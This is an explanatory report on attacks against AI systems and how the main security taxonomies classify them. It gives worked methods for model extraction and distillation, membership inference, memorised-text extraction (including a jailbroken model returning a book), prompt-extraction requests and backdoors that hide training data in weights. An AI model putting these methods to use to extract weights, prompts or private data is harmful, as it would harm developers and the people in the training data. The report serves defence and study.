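A limit on the length of each answer caps the computation it uses, whatever the cause. But it also cuts short the reasoning on difficult questions that need more, and an attacker can prevent an answer by making the model use its whole allowance on the decoy. The operator can set different limits for different tasks, since summarising a fault report should never take as long as proving a theorem. For a system in a car, the limit is a deadline, and the car must be able to act safely without the model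 if it misses that deadline.

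## Reverse engineering and the leak of training data

Some attacks extract information that a system's owner wants to keep secret, such as the model's weights or training images, without changing how the system behaves. ETSI calls this reverse engineering and NIST calls it privacy compromise, but the two terms do not cover exactly the same attacks.

ETSI describes reverse engineering without formally defining it. Most AI systems accept inputs and return outputs without revealing their logic, algorithms or parameters, and their owners usually keep the training data confidential too. Reverse engineering means working out this hidden information from what an outsider can observe. ETSI treats attacks on training data as "highly related" to reverse engineering but discusses them elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues class both as privacy compromises, meaning any unintended leak of restricted or proprietary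 information, including details of a model's training data, weights or architecture. They divide these into data privacy attacks and model privacy attacks.

The distinction between reverse engineering and training data leaks matters because they harm different people. A company loses money when someone copies its weights, while a leak of training data may expose someone who has never dealt with the company. The defences also differ, because the strongest protection for training data does not stop a competitor from copying the model. "Confidentiality" is therefore the better general term, and "privacy" is clearer if reserved for information about people.

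An attacker may be after any of four targets, and can often get one without the others.

| Target | What the attacker learns | In the road-sign system |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The kind of model, its layers and their sizes | A competitor learns how large a network the job needs |
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | A competitor can run and modify the supplier's classifier |
| Function | How to give the same answers, perhaps with different weights | A competitor trains a new classifier on the supplier's answers |
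| Training data | Whether the data included a certain record, or what the record contained | An outsider recovers a picture that shows someone's number plate |

The developer's system prompt is an additional target in language models, and it fits none of these rows. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small set of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the whole conversation, recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some models. Each application has its own prompt, so two companies using the same model risk leaking different secrets.

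### Solving for the weights

Model extraction copies a model's weights or function through queries. The simplest method treats each answer as an equation. Suppose an online service judges signs by two measurements, redness x₁ and roundness x₂, and returns the probability that the sign is a stop sign. It uses logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

The attacker knows this formula but not the weights w₁ and w₂ or the bias b. Taking the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), undoes the exponential and leaves the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Three queries are then enough to solve for the three unknowns.

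| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The bias is 0.5, so the weights are 2 and −1. The attacker now has the whole model and no longer needs to pay for queries.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a logistic regression with d inputs can be copied with d + 1 queries that return confidence values. They tested extraction on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, attacking models they had trained in their own accounts. One Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and another took 1,485 queries. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. BigML used decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions and can't be copied by solving equations. But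 each path through a tree tended to return its own confidence value, so the attackers could tell paths apart and map the tree. The larger of two trees took 4,013 queries, which would have cost between about $0.40 and $20 at BigML's prices.

Returning only the label, the obvious defence, slows the attack but does not prevent it. In the example, the attacker can still search for the points where the label changes. With redness at 0, the label switches from "stop" to "not stop" when roundness passes 0.5, so 0.5w₂ + b = 0. With roundness at 1, it switches when redness passes 0.25, so 0.25w₁ + w₂ + b = 0. These equations give w₂ = −2b and w₁ = 4b. The attacker does not need to know b, because every positive value of b produces the same labels. Finding each switching point to within a thousandth takes about ten queries, so the attack needs roughly 20 queries instead of three. Tramèr and colleagues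 likewise found that hiding the confidence values made extraction up to 100 times slower for some models, but their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of the input space for several kinds of model.

Extracting a model can also reveal its training data. Some models, such as kernel logistic regression, store training examples, so whoever copies the model gets information about those examples. An attacker may also want a copy to design evasion attacks with full knowledge of the weights.

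Neural networks are harder to extract. Two networks whose internal units are in a different order can compute the same function, and an attacker who queries them cannot tell them apart, so in general the attacker cannot recover the exact weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that even recovering an equivalent network is computationally intractable in the worst case. Attackers have still extracted small networks, because the proof does not show that every network is hard to extract.

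### One layer of a commercial language model

The methods that worked on small networks do not scale to commercial language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues instead recovered the last layer of several such models using only the API, through which customers' programs send requests (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

A language model turns a prompt p into a list of h internal numbers, g(p), and multiplies it by a matrix W to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

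z = W · g(p)

The vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, h, so the token scores cannot all vary independently. If h were 1 and the vocabulary had three tokens, the model might score them (2, 4, 6) for one prompt and (3, 6, 9) for the next, always in the proportion 1 : 2 : 3. An observer could infer that a single internal number determined all three scores. In a real model, once the attacker has collected scores for more than h prompts, each new list is a linear combination of earlier ones. The attacker can therefore find h by counting the linearly independent lists. The same lists also reveal the output weight matrix, W, except for an unknown linear transformation that the rest of the network could cancel out.

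No commercial API returned every token's score, but several returned a list of the few most likely tokens with their probabilities and let customers add a bonus to any token's score. An attacker could give an unlikely token a large enough bonus to bring it into the list, then subtract the bonus to find its original score.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and confirmed that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200 and estimated that extracting its full last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had given permission and helped to confirm the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

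The last layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it contains about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or less than 2%. The attack was the first to take exact weights from a commercial language model, but it didn't recover enough to run the model. Its more practical result was the width, which companies keep secret and which often indicates a model's total size.

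### Distillation

A competitor can build a useful model without the original's weights through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A distiller usually wants accuracy on some set of tasks, whereas Carlini and colleagues wanted fidelity, meaning the same answers as the original on every input. Avoiding the teacher's mistakes makes a student more useful, even though it lowers fidelity.

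In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | What it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and Claude's grading of answers for use in training |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
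| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents for coding and tool use |

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces examples for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of ordinary customers. Because a single request looked innocent, Anthropic searched for thousands of similar requests aimed at one skill.

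Other developers have made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google counted over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models in a single campaign. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to the legal and policy journal Just Security.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may mean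 later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student gained. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. But a small set of well-chosen examples can matter a great deal in post-training, where a model learns to reason and use tools. Measuring the effect would require training the same student with and without the teacher's answers, and none of these accusations includes such a comparison.

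### Hidden reasoning

A reasoning model's intermediate steps, which developers often hide from customers, make good training material. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security in which student models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, reports a campaign that began in early July to extract reasoning that a model was supposed to keep hidden. The operators manipulated their conversations with the model so that it reproduced this reasoning. They did not break any encryption or enter a database. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated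 with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

By November, OpenAI had added two defences. One scans the requests a model sends to outside tools for copied reasoning. The other discards the saved reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, so an attacker cannot change the context and then ask the model to explain its previous thoughts. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests used attacks that OpenAI knew about, so attackers who adapt to the defences may do better.

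O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to supervise their agents. The first sign that an agent has stopped following orders often appears in this reasoning, and a customer who cannot see it may notice only after the agent has done damage.

### Permission and method

Companies that distil a competitor's model usually break its terms of service, even though they receive the same access through the interface as every other customer. Distillation counts as reverse engineering because of its method, and as an attack only if it is done without permission. A company that distils its own model and a competitor that distils it through false accounts both reproduce the model's function from its outputs. Both fit ETSI's description, whose first example is the reproduction of a system's functionality.

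It is less clear that distillation violates confidentiality. A paying customer is authorised to read the answers, and the terms forbid only a particular use of them. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argues that trade secret law protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs. The case would be different if distillers obtained hidden reasoning or full token probabilities. By this test, the campaign that OpenAI described breached confidentiality, while collecting millions of ordinary answers through false accounts was mainly a breach of contract and a fraud about identity. A developer could reasonably reply that the answers together reveal how to reproduce the model's skills, which no single answer does. This is a real loss, but "confidentiality" describes it badly because the developer sells those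 skills to the public.

A distiller may never query the teacher. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct attacks may be easy to stop, but that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to prevent. When a distiller buys conversations, the teacher's developer sees only normal traffic from real customers. A student can also learn from a teacher's answers by accident, if people have posted them on websites that the student's developer collects for pretraining. An analyst should therefore record how the student's developer obtained the outputs separately from how it used them.

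Stealing the file that contains the weights differs from reverse engineering because the thief gets the exact design, weights and function without inferring anything from the model's behaviour. This is ordinary data theft, so the defences are access controls and encryption rather than limits on queries. It still violates confidentiality, and it is worse for the owner than any extraction attack described above. Reading weights from a chip's power use is closer to reverse engineering, because the attacker has to reconstruct them from physical traces.

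Publishing the weights leaves nothing to steal among the first three targets in the table. The training data may still be secret, but anyone who downloads the model can search it for traces of that data, with full knowledge of the model and no limit on queries.

### Was this record in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the training data included it. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals that person's diagnosis.

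Training lowers a model's loss on the examples it uses, so the model tends to be more confident about them than about similar new ones. The simplest attack calculates the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below the average for training examples. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. A confidence of 99% means a loss of about 0.01, and 80% means about 0.22. If the average training loss is 0.05, the attacker guesses that a record with 99% confidence was in the training data and one with 80% was not.

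This goes wrong with easy pictures, because any competent classifier is confident about a clean stop sign in sunlight. A better method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), asks how confident the model would have been without the picture. The attacker trains substitute models, some with the picture and some without it, and compares the target with both groups. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer average 4 in models that trained on the picture and 2 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the target's log-odds are 4.5, then assuming normal distributions, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

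exp[((4.5 − 2)² − (4.5 − 4)²) / 2] = e³ ≈ 20

The observation is 20 times as likely if the picture was in the training data as if it was not. But if the attacker is checking a large collection in which only one picture in 100 was used for training, the odds that this picture was used are 20 to 99, so a guess of "member" is right only about 17% of the time. Researchers therefore judge these attacks by how many members they find while wrongly flagging very few non-members, as well as by average accuracy.

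Membership inference works poorly on the pretraining data of large language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied LiRA to models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attack did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under practical conditions. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. A likely reason for the weak result is that most documents appear only once or a few times in training, among billions of others. Attackers who target a commercial model are worse off than these researchers because they cannot afford to train many substitutes of the same size.

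Some earlier reports of successful membership inference were misleading. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that some tests had drawn their members (texts in the training data) and non-members from different periods. An attack could do well on such a test by recognising newer text, without detecting whether the model had been trained on it. This matters for anyone who wants to use membership inference as evidence that a developer trained on a certain book or article.

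In property inference, an attacker tries to learn about the training data as a whole. For example, a competitor might try to learn what share of the road-sign pictures came from Poland, which would suggest where the supplier planned to sell. This reveals no individual's record, but the supplier may care more about this secret than about any single picture.

### Model inversion

Model inversion works backwards from an output to an input. An attacker can start with a grey picture and adjust its pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence in a chosen category. How much this reveals depends on the category. The result may resemble a real person if the model is a face recognition system where each category is one person, but in the road-sign classifier it would resemble a generic stop sign, which reveals nothing secret.

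ETSI defines inversion as using a prediction and access to the model to find the inference input, which is the data a user submitted. Vassilev and colleagues describe inversion as recovering typical examples of a category from the training data, and say that it produces images similar to the training images but cannot directly reconstruct them. Inversion in ETSI's sense violates the confidentiality of users, while the other kind violates that of people in the training set, so a report of "model inversion" should specify whose data the attacker recovered.

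Data reconstruction recovers actual training records. Researchers have done this for some small classifiers using only the weights, and for others by assuming the attacker knows every training record except one. That assumption is unrealistic but useful for testing whether a defence holds against the strongest possible attacker.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists model extraction separately from six attacks that gather training data: membership inference, attribute inference, property inference, model inversion, data reconstruction and data extraction. In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of someone's record infers a missing fact, such as a diagnosis. NIST's taxonomy puts attribute inference, model inversion and data reconstruction under one identifier.

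### Memorised text

Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training text word for word. To extract such text, an attacker gives the model the beginning of a passage or generates a large amount of text, then uses membership inference to pick out the parts the model probably memorised.

Developers can measure memorisation with canaries, invented secrets that they insert into the training data. Suppose the canary is a random six-digit number. After training, the developer ranks all 1,000,000 possible numbers by how likely the model finds them and calculates

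exposure = log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank)

If the model ranks the true number first, the exposure is about 20 bits and an attacker can find it immediately. A number the model has not memorised would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about one bit.

Published results on real text vary greatly. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that the largest open-weight models they tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, tested commercial models, which have filters and training meant to prevent the extraction of memorised text. They supplied the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word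 for word, and Grok 3 returned 70.3%. A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8%. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after returning 4.0%. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

A famous book is unusually easy to extract from a model because the web contains many copies and quotations of it. Repeating it may infringe copyright, but it does not reveal a secret. A private email that appears once in the training data is much harder to extract, but leaking it does much more damage. Vassilev and colleagues cite tests in which some models revealed email addresses more than 8% of the time, though they often attributed the addresses to the wrong person. The researchers also report that larger models are more prone to reproducing training data exactly, and that an attacker who already knows part of a text can extract more of it. Fine-tuning can also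 bring out personal information from the pretraining data, which helps attackers who are able to fine-tune the model.

### Training code that hides data

The leaks described so far happen by accident during ordinary training. A dishonest programmer can also write training code that deliberately stores data in the model. If the road-sign supplier lets a contractor train on its pictures inside a locked-down computer, and only the finished model may leave, the contractor could still take pictures out by hiding them in the model.

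The contractor can hide data in the least significant bits of the weights. Using the lowest eight bits of each weight changes its value by less than 0.01%. In a network with 10 million 32-bit weights, those bits hold 10 megabytes, enough for more than 3,000 uncompressed colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The contractor needs a copy of the weights to read the hidden data, which is lost if the supplier compresses the model to 4 bits per weight before release.

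A contractor who can only query the finished model can use the synthetic pictures with coded labels described earlier, but this is much slower. One 32-by-32 picture contains 24,576 bits. At about three bits per synthetic picture, the contractor would need to put more than 8,000 synthetic pictures in the training data and later make the same number of queries. Compression that preserves the model's answers would probably preserve the encoded data too.

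ETSI appears to have such attacks in mind when it says the "main vulnerability" of deployed models is a backdoor that compromises the training set's confidentiality. The word "backdoor" fits the second method, since the synthetic pictures act as triggers and the secret labels as the hidden behaviour. It fits the first method less well, because reading bits out of a file involves no trigger.

The word "main" is harder to justify, because a backdoor attacker must interfere with training, while membership inference and text extraction need only access to the finished model. ETSI cites one experimental paper on hidden data and no real incident, whereas researchers have extracted memorised text from commercial models that nobody had designed to leak. A backdoor is the more serious threat only when an outsider writes the training code and the supplier has blocked every other way for the data to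 leave. It can then leak exact records on demand, including records that a normally trained model would never have memorised. In most deployed models, unintended memorisation is more likely to cause a leak.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

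Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result. A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is negligible and an attacker begins with even odds that a record was in the data, the model cannot raise the attacker's confidence above e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 52% for ε = 0.1 and 88% for ε = 2.

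The usual method of differentially private training limits each example's influence on the model. At every step, the computer calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and adds random noise. The noise hides whether any one example was in the training data, but it also makes the model less accurate because it obscures some of what the model should learn, especially from rare examples.

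Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how differential privacy can reduce a language model's usefulness. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) and described its usefulness as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2. When Google gave it the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data, it showed no detectable tendency to continue them word for word.

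VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. If the same secret appears in ten sequences, the protection for all ten together weakens to ε = 20, which makes the factor e^ε in the formula about 485 million. Many organisations choose a large ε to preserve accuracy. The 2020 US census used 19.61, which allows a result to be more than 300 million times as likely with a person's record as without it. The real leakage is probably far smaller, because the formula describes the worst case, but at such a large ε the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

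Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction, because it protects records and not weights, and experiments have found that it does not stop property inference either. It also works only if the training code adds the noise, which the contractor in the locked-down computer could leave out. Vassilev and colleagues recommend checking the guarantee by experiment, for instance by inserting canaries and trying to detect them in the finished model. This can expose a broken implementation, but a contractor who recognises the canaries could remove them before training.

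## How the main taxonomies sort the same attack

Security teams use taxonomies to report incidents, plan tests and learn from other organisations, which is possible only if everyone sorts attacks in much the same way. The categories should therefore not overlap or leave anything out. In mathematical terms, the categories C₁ to Cₙ should partition the set A of all attacks:

Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j, and C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ = A

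Two people who sort the same attack should also reach the same answer, which a partition does not guarantee. Dividing attacks into "serious" and "minor" puts each one in exactly one category, but analysts would often disagree about which.

Statisticians measure agreement of this kind with Cohen's kappa. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) mentions it as a way to compare two AI systems that sort the same items, and it works just as well for human analysts. If p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

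κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two analysts classify each of 100 incidents as a violation of integrity or availability. Both choose integrity for 70 incidents and availability for 10, and they disagree about the other 20. They agree on 80% of the incidents, but each analyst chose integrity 80% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa is only 0.375.

### Five organising principles

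To compare the main schemes, suppose the road-sign supplier stops training its own classifier and downloads a finished one from a public website. The publisher trained the model on poisoned pictures, so it reads any stop sign with a small yellow square as a speed limit sign. The supplier adapts the model and installs it in cars. Later, someone sticks a yellow square on a stop sign.

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the lifecycle stage, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The system is either predictive, like a classifier, or generative, like a chatbot. For predictive systems, two stages, three goals and three levels of knowledge give 18 combinations, before counting the six kinds of capability. NIST's index lists well-known attacks rather than every combination. It groups them by system type and then mostly by goal,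 and gives each an identifier, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. The publisher of the road-sign model attacks a predictive system during training, targets its integrity and starts with full knowledge of it. The publisher must control both the training pictures and the sign in front of the camera, a combination that Vassilev and colleagues find only in backdoor attacks.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's scheme of June 2025 sorts attacks by technical method instead. Kiribuchi and colleagues list eleven attacks, lettered A to K, and link them to a separate list of eleven impacts, grouped under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Where an attack has several names, they usually keep the one that describes the mechanism, so they prefer "prompt injection" to "jailbreak", which describes the result. Two exceptions are "model extraction" and "training data-related information gathering",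 which describe what the attacker obtains. Kiribuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they kept some familiar terms because no established name described the method.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given step, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it. One attack normally involves several steps and so appears under several tactics. In the road-sign example, the publisher's preparation counts as resource development, the supplier's download as initial access, and the backdoor as persistence, which means keeping that access.

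ATLAS has grown quickly. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* traces it to a matrix that MITRE, Microsoft and others published in 2020. The version described in MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) had 30 techniques and 15 case studies, and by September 2025 ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Release 2026.05, dated 27 May (MITRE, 2026), has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 170 techniques, probably because it includes sub-techniques, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so an incident report that refers to ATLAS should state which release it used.

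The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes short lists of the most important risks. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply chain vulnerabilities and leakage of system prompts. Such a list helps a developer decide what to fix first, but its entries overlap. For example, an injected instruction that makes a model reveal its system prompt is both prompt injection and system prompt leakage. The list also covers only language models, so it doesn't apply to the road-sign classifier.

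ETSI calls its scheme an ontology. In a taxonomy, the basic relation is "is a", as in "forgery is a manipulation" and "manipulation is a threat". An ontology adds other relations, such as "a threat agent enacts a threat", and each relation can be read in reverse. ETSI introduced these relations because an attack with several parts is hard to express in a simple tree. For example, an attacker may have to impersonate an authorised user before corrupting any data. ETSI also acknowledges that most ontologies cover a single field. A potato is a nightshade in botany and a foodstuff in cookery, and the botanical classification is little help to a cook. Similarly, when a model is backdoored, a network engineer may see a malicious file where a data scientist sees a bad training set.

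The table shows where each scheme puts the road-sign model.

| Scheme | Classification of the backdoored model | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Backdoor poisoning (.023), model poisoning as an integrity violation (.026) or model poisoning as a supply chain attack (.051) | Three identifiers fit |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Data poisoning (D) or model poisoning (C), with model malfunction as the impact | The choice depends on how the publisher made the backdoor |
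| MITRE ATLAS | Poison training data, publish a poisoned model, compromise the AI supply chain, evade the model | No single step stands for the whole attack |
| OWASP Top 10 for language models | Supply chain vulnerabilities is the nearest entry | The classifier is not a language model |
| ETSI ontology | Data poisoning, which is information corruption, which is manipulation | The supply chain appears only in the relations between supplier, publisher and model |

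Any classification by method has the same difficulty as the Japanese scheme. The supplier has only the finished weights and may never learn whether the publisher poisoned the pictures or edited the weights directly. To classify the attack by goal, the supplier has to guess what the publisher wanted, although the yellow square is a strong hint. ATLAS requires less knowledge of the attack, because the supplier can record the steps that left evidence and leave the others blank.

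### One technique with three identifiers

Kiribuchi and colleagues criticize NIST for describing the same attacks repeatedly. Model poisoning is NISTAML.011 when it violates availability, .026 when it violates integrity and .051 when it comes through the supply chain. They also regard indirect prompt injection (.015) and misaligned outputs (.027) as the same attack described in terms of different objectives. The repetition goes well beyond these examples, since the index has 36 entries but only 23 different identifiers. NIST acknowledged in June 2025 that the page where the index begins contains an error, so these totals may change slightly.

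NIST's sorting by goal is defensible because one technique can serve several goals. An attacker who can edit the weights might ruin the classifier's overall accuracy or make it misread a single sign. Defenders need different advice for each outcome, because an ordinary accuracy test would probably catch only the first.

This justifies listing one identifier under several goals, as NIST often does. Clean-label poisoning, for example, has the same identifier under availability and integrity. But it does not justify giving model poisoning three identifiers. Supply chain attacks are also out of place in a list of goals, because "supply chain" describes how an attack arrives. The road-sign model, for example, both arrived through the supply chain and violates integrity.

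Separate identifiers make it easy to miscount incidents. If ten companies each report a backdoored model, five under .026 and five under .051, a search for either identifier finds only half of the reports. Searching for both without removing duplicates may count a company twice if it used both identifiers.

The Japanese scheme avoids this by listing attacks and impacts separately. Its lookup table contains 19 links between them. Prompt injection appears once in the list of attacks but is linked to six of the eleven impacts. This structure is better, but the links are incomplete. If the supplier's cars misread stop signs, an investigator would naturally look up "model malfunction". The table lists data poisoning, evasion and Rowhammer (an attack on computer memory) as possible causes. It omits model poisoning, which Kiribuchi and colleagues link only to leaks of training data, misleading explanations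 of a model's decisions, and wasted computation. An investigator who relied on the table might never check whether someone had edited the weights.

The Japanese list is shorter partly because it covers less. Kiribuchi and colleagues leave out federated learning because it does not fit the kind of system they assume. According to Vassilev and colleagues, model poisoning is most common in federated learning and in supply chain attacks. Some of the repetition in NIST's taxonomy therefore comes from cases that the Japanese list leaves out.

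NIST is revising its taxonomy. The draft of 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December, uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems and has a separate index of attacks on them. This makes advice about agents easier to find, but incident counts will become harder to compare if NIST gives existing techniques new identifiers in that index.

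### When wrong answers become an outage

The schemes also differ on when wrong answers violate availability. Under ETSI's scheme, enough wrong answers can also amount to a loss of availability. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system's services, and they count predictions that suit the attacker as an integrity violation.

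The two definitions often give the same result, because NIST also counts poisoning that ruins a model on nearly all inputs as an attack on availability. They differ when the attacker gets exactly the wrong answers they wanted and those errors make the system useless. Suppose 5% of road signs are stop signs and a poisoned classifier reads all of them as speed limits. It still reads the other 95% correctly, and every error suits the attacker, so the attack is an integrity violation under NIST's definition. Under ETSI's approach, the classifier has also become unavailable, because no carmaker could leave it in use.

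Kiribuchi and colleagues, by contrast, count only computational waste as an availability impact. They treat wrong answers as a malfunction and a loss of integrity, no matter how many answers are wrong.

| What happens to the classifier | ETSI | NIST | Japan AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker makes it misread one stop sign | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| Poisoned data makes it wrong about most signs | Integrity and availability | Availability | Integrity |
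| Poisoned data makes it read every stop sign as a speed limit | Integrity, and arguably availability | Integrity | Integrity |
| An attacker's inputs make it slow but leave its answers correct | Availability | Availability | Availability |

The label can affect how an organisation responds. The usual remedy for an outage is spare capacity, such as a second server that takes over when the first fails. This does not help with a poisoned classifier, because a spare copy gives the same wrong answers as the original. The supplier needs clean weights and may have to retrain the model to get them. ETSI considers the ability to reverse an attack's effects a key part of integrity, which is a good reason to record a ruined classifier as an integrity failure even if its owner has also had to switch it off.

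The table shows one availability violation under the Japanese scheme, two under NIST's, and two or three under ETSI's. A count of such violations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scheme the analysts used.

### What each scheme leaves out

When Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their list with the others, they found two attacks that NIST's taxonomy did not cover. One was code injection, in which opening a model file runs a hidden program. The other was adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker uses further training to remove a model's safeguards or extract its training data. They also found that ATLAS did not cover attribute inference, property inference, prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning or Rowhammer. In prompt stealing, an attacker works out the prompt behind someone else's output, such as a generated picture.

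This comparison is somewhat out of date, and some of the five gaps may have closed since it was made. Cunningham and Dotter report that a project MITRE completed in April 2026 helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about agents and language models. Rowhammer is the only hardware attack among the eleven Japanese categories.

Other gaps are deliberate. NIST excludes attacks on the underlying platforms. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume an organisation already has ordinary security in place, and exclude the theft of a model by someone who breaks into a server. These exclusions keep the lists focused on machine learning, but an organisation that uses only one list could prepare for model extraction and still lose its weights through a stolen password. ATLAS covers more of these attacks because it includes tactics from ordinary intrusions, such as credential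 access and privilege escalation.

### Do real attackers use the catalogued attacks?

Real attacks on AI systems often use familiar methods. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on AI systems exposed to the internet, including the exploitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different language models. The attackers collected passwords and keys, made sure they could return, and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, all of which they could have done on almost any server. But a gateway is an unusually valuable target because it may hold keys to several AI services.

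Even attackers who target a model's decisions may use simple methods. For example, attackers got the fake login pages past a commercial detector using only cropping, masking or blurring, without the calculations behind most published evasion attacks.

In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) tried to measure what goes wrong in practice by sorting 133 incidents into nine categories. A public database had recorded the incidents between 30 May and 17 November 2025.

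| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs, such as invented facts | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| All six other categories | 9 | 7% |

The six other categories include poisoning, privacy attacks, adversarial inputs and theft of intellectual property, the subjects of most research on attacks. On this evidence, they rarely cause public incidents. But "misuse" covers prompt injection and jailbreaks as well as deepfakes and disinformation, so the 81 cases combine attacks on AI systems with harm people did using them. Nobody can tell from the total how many were attacks in NIST's sense.

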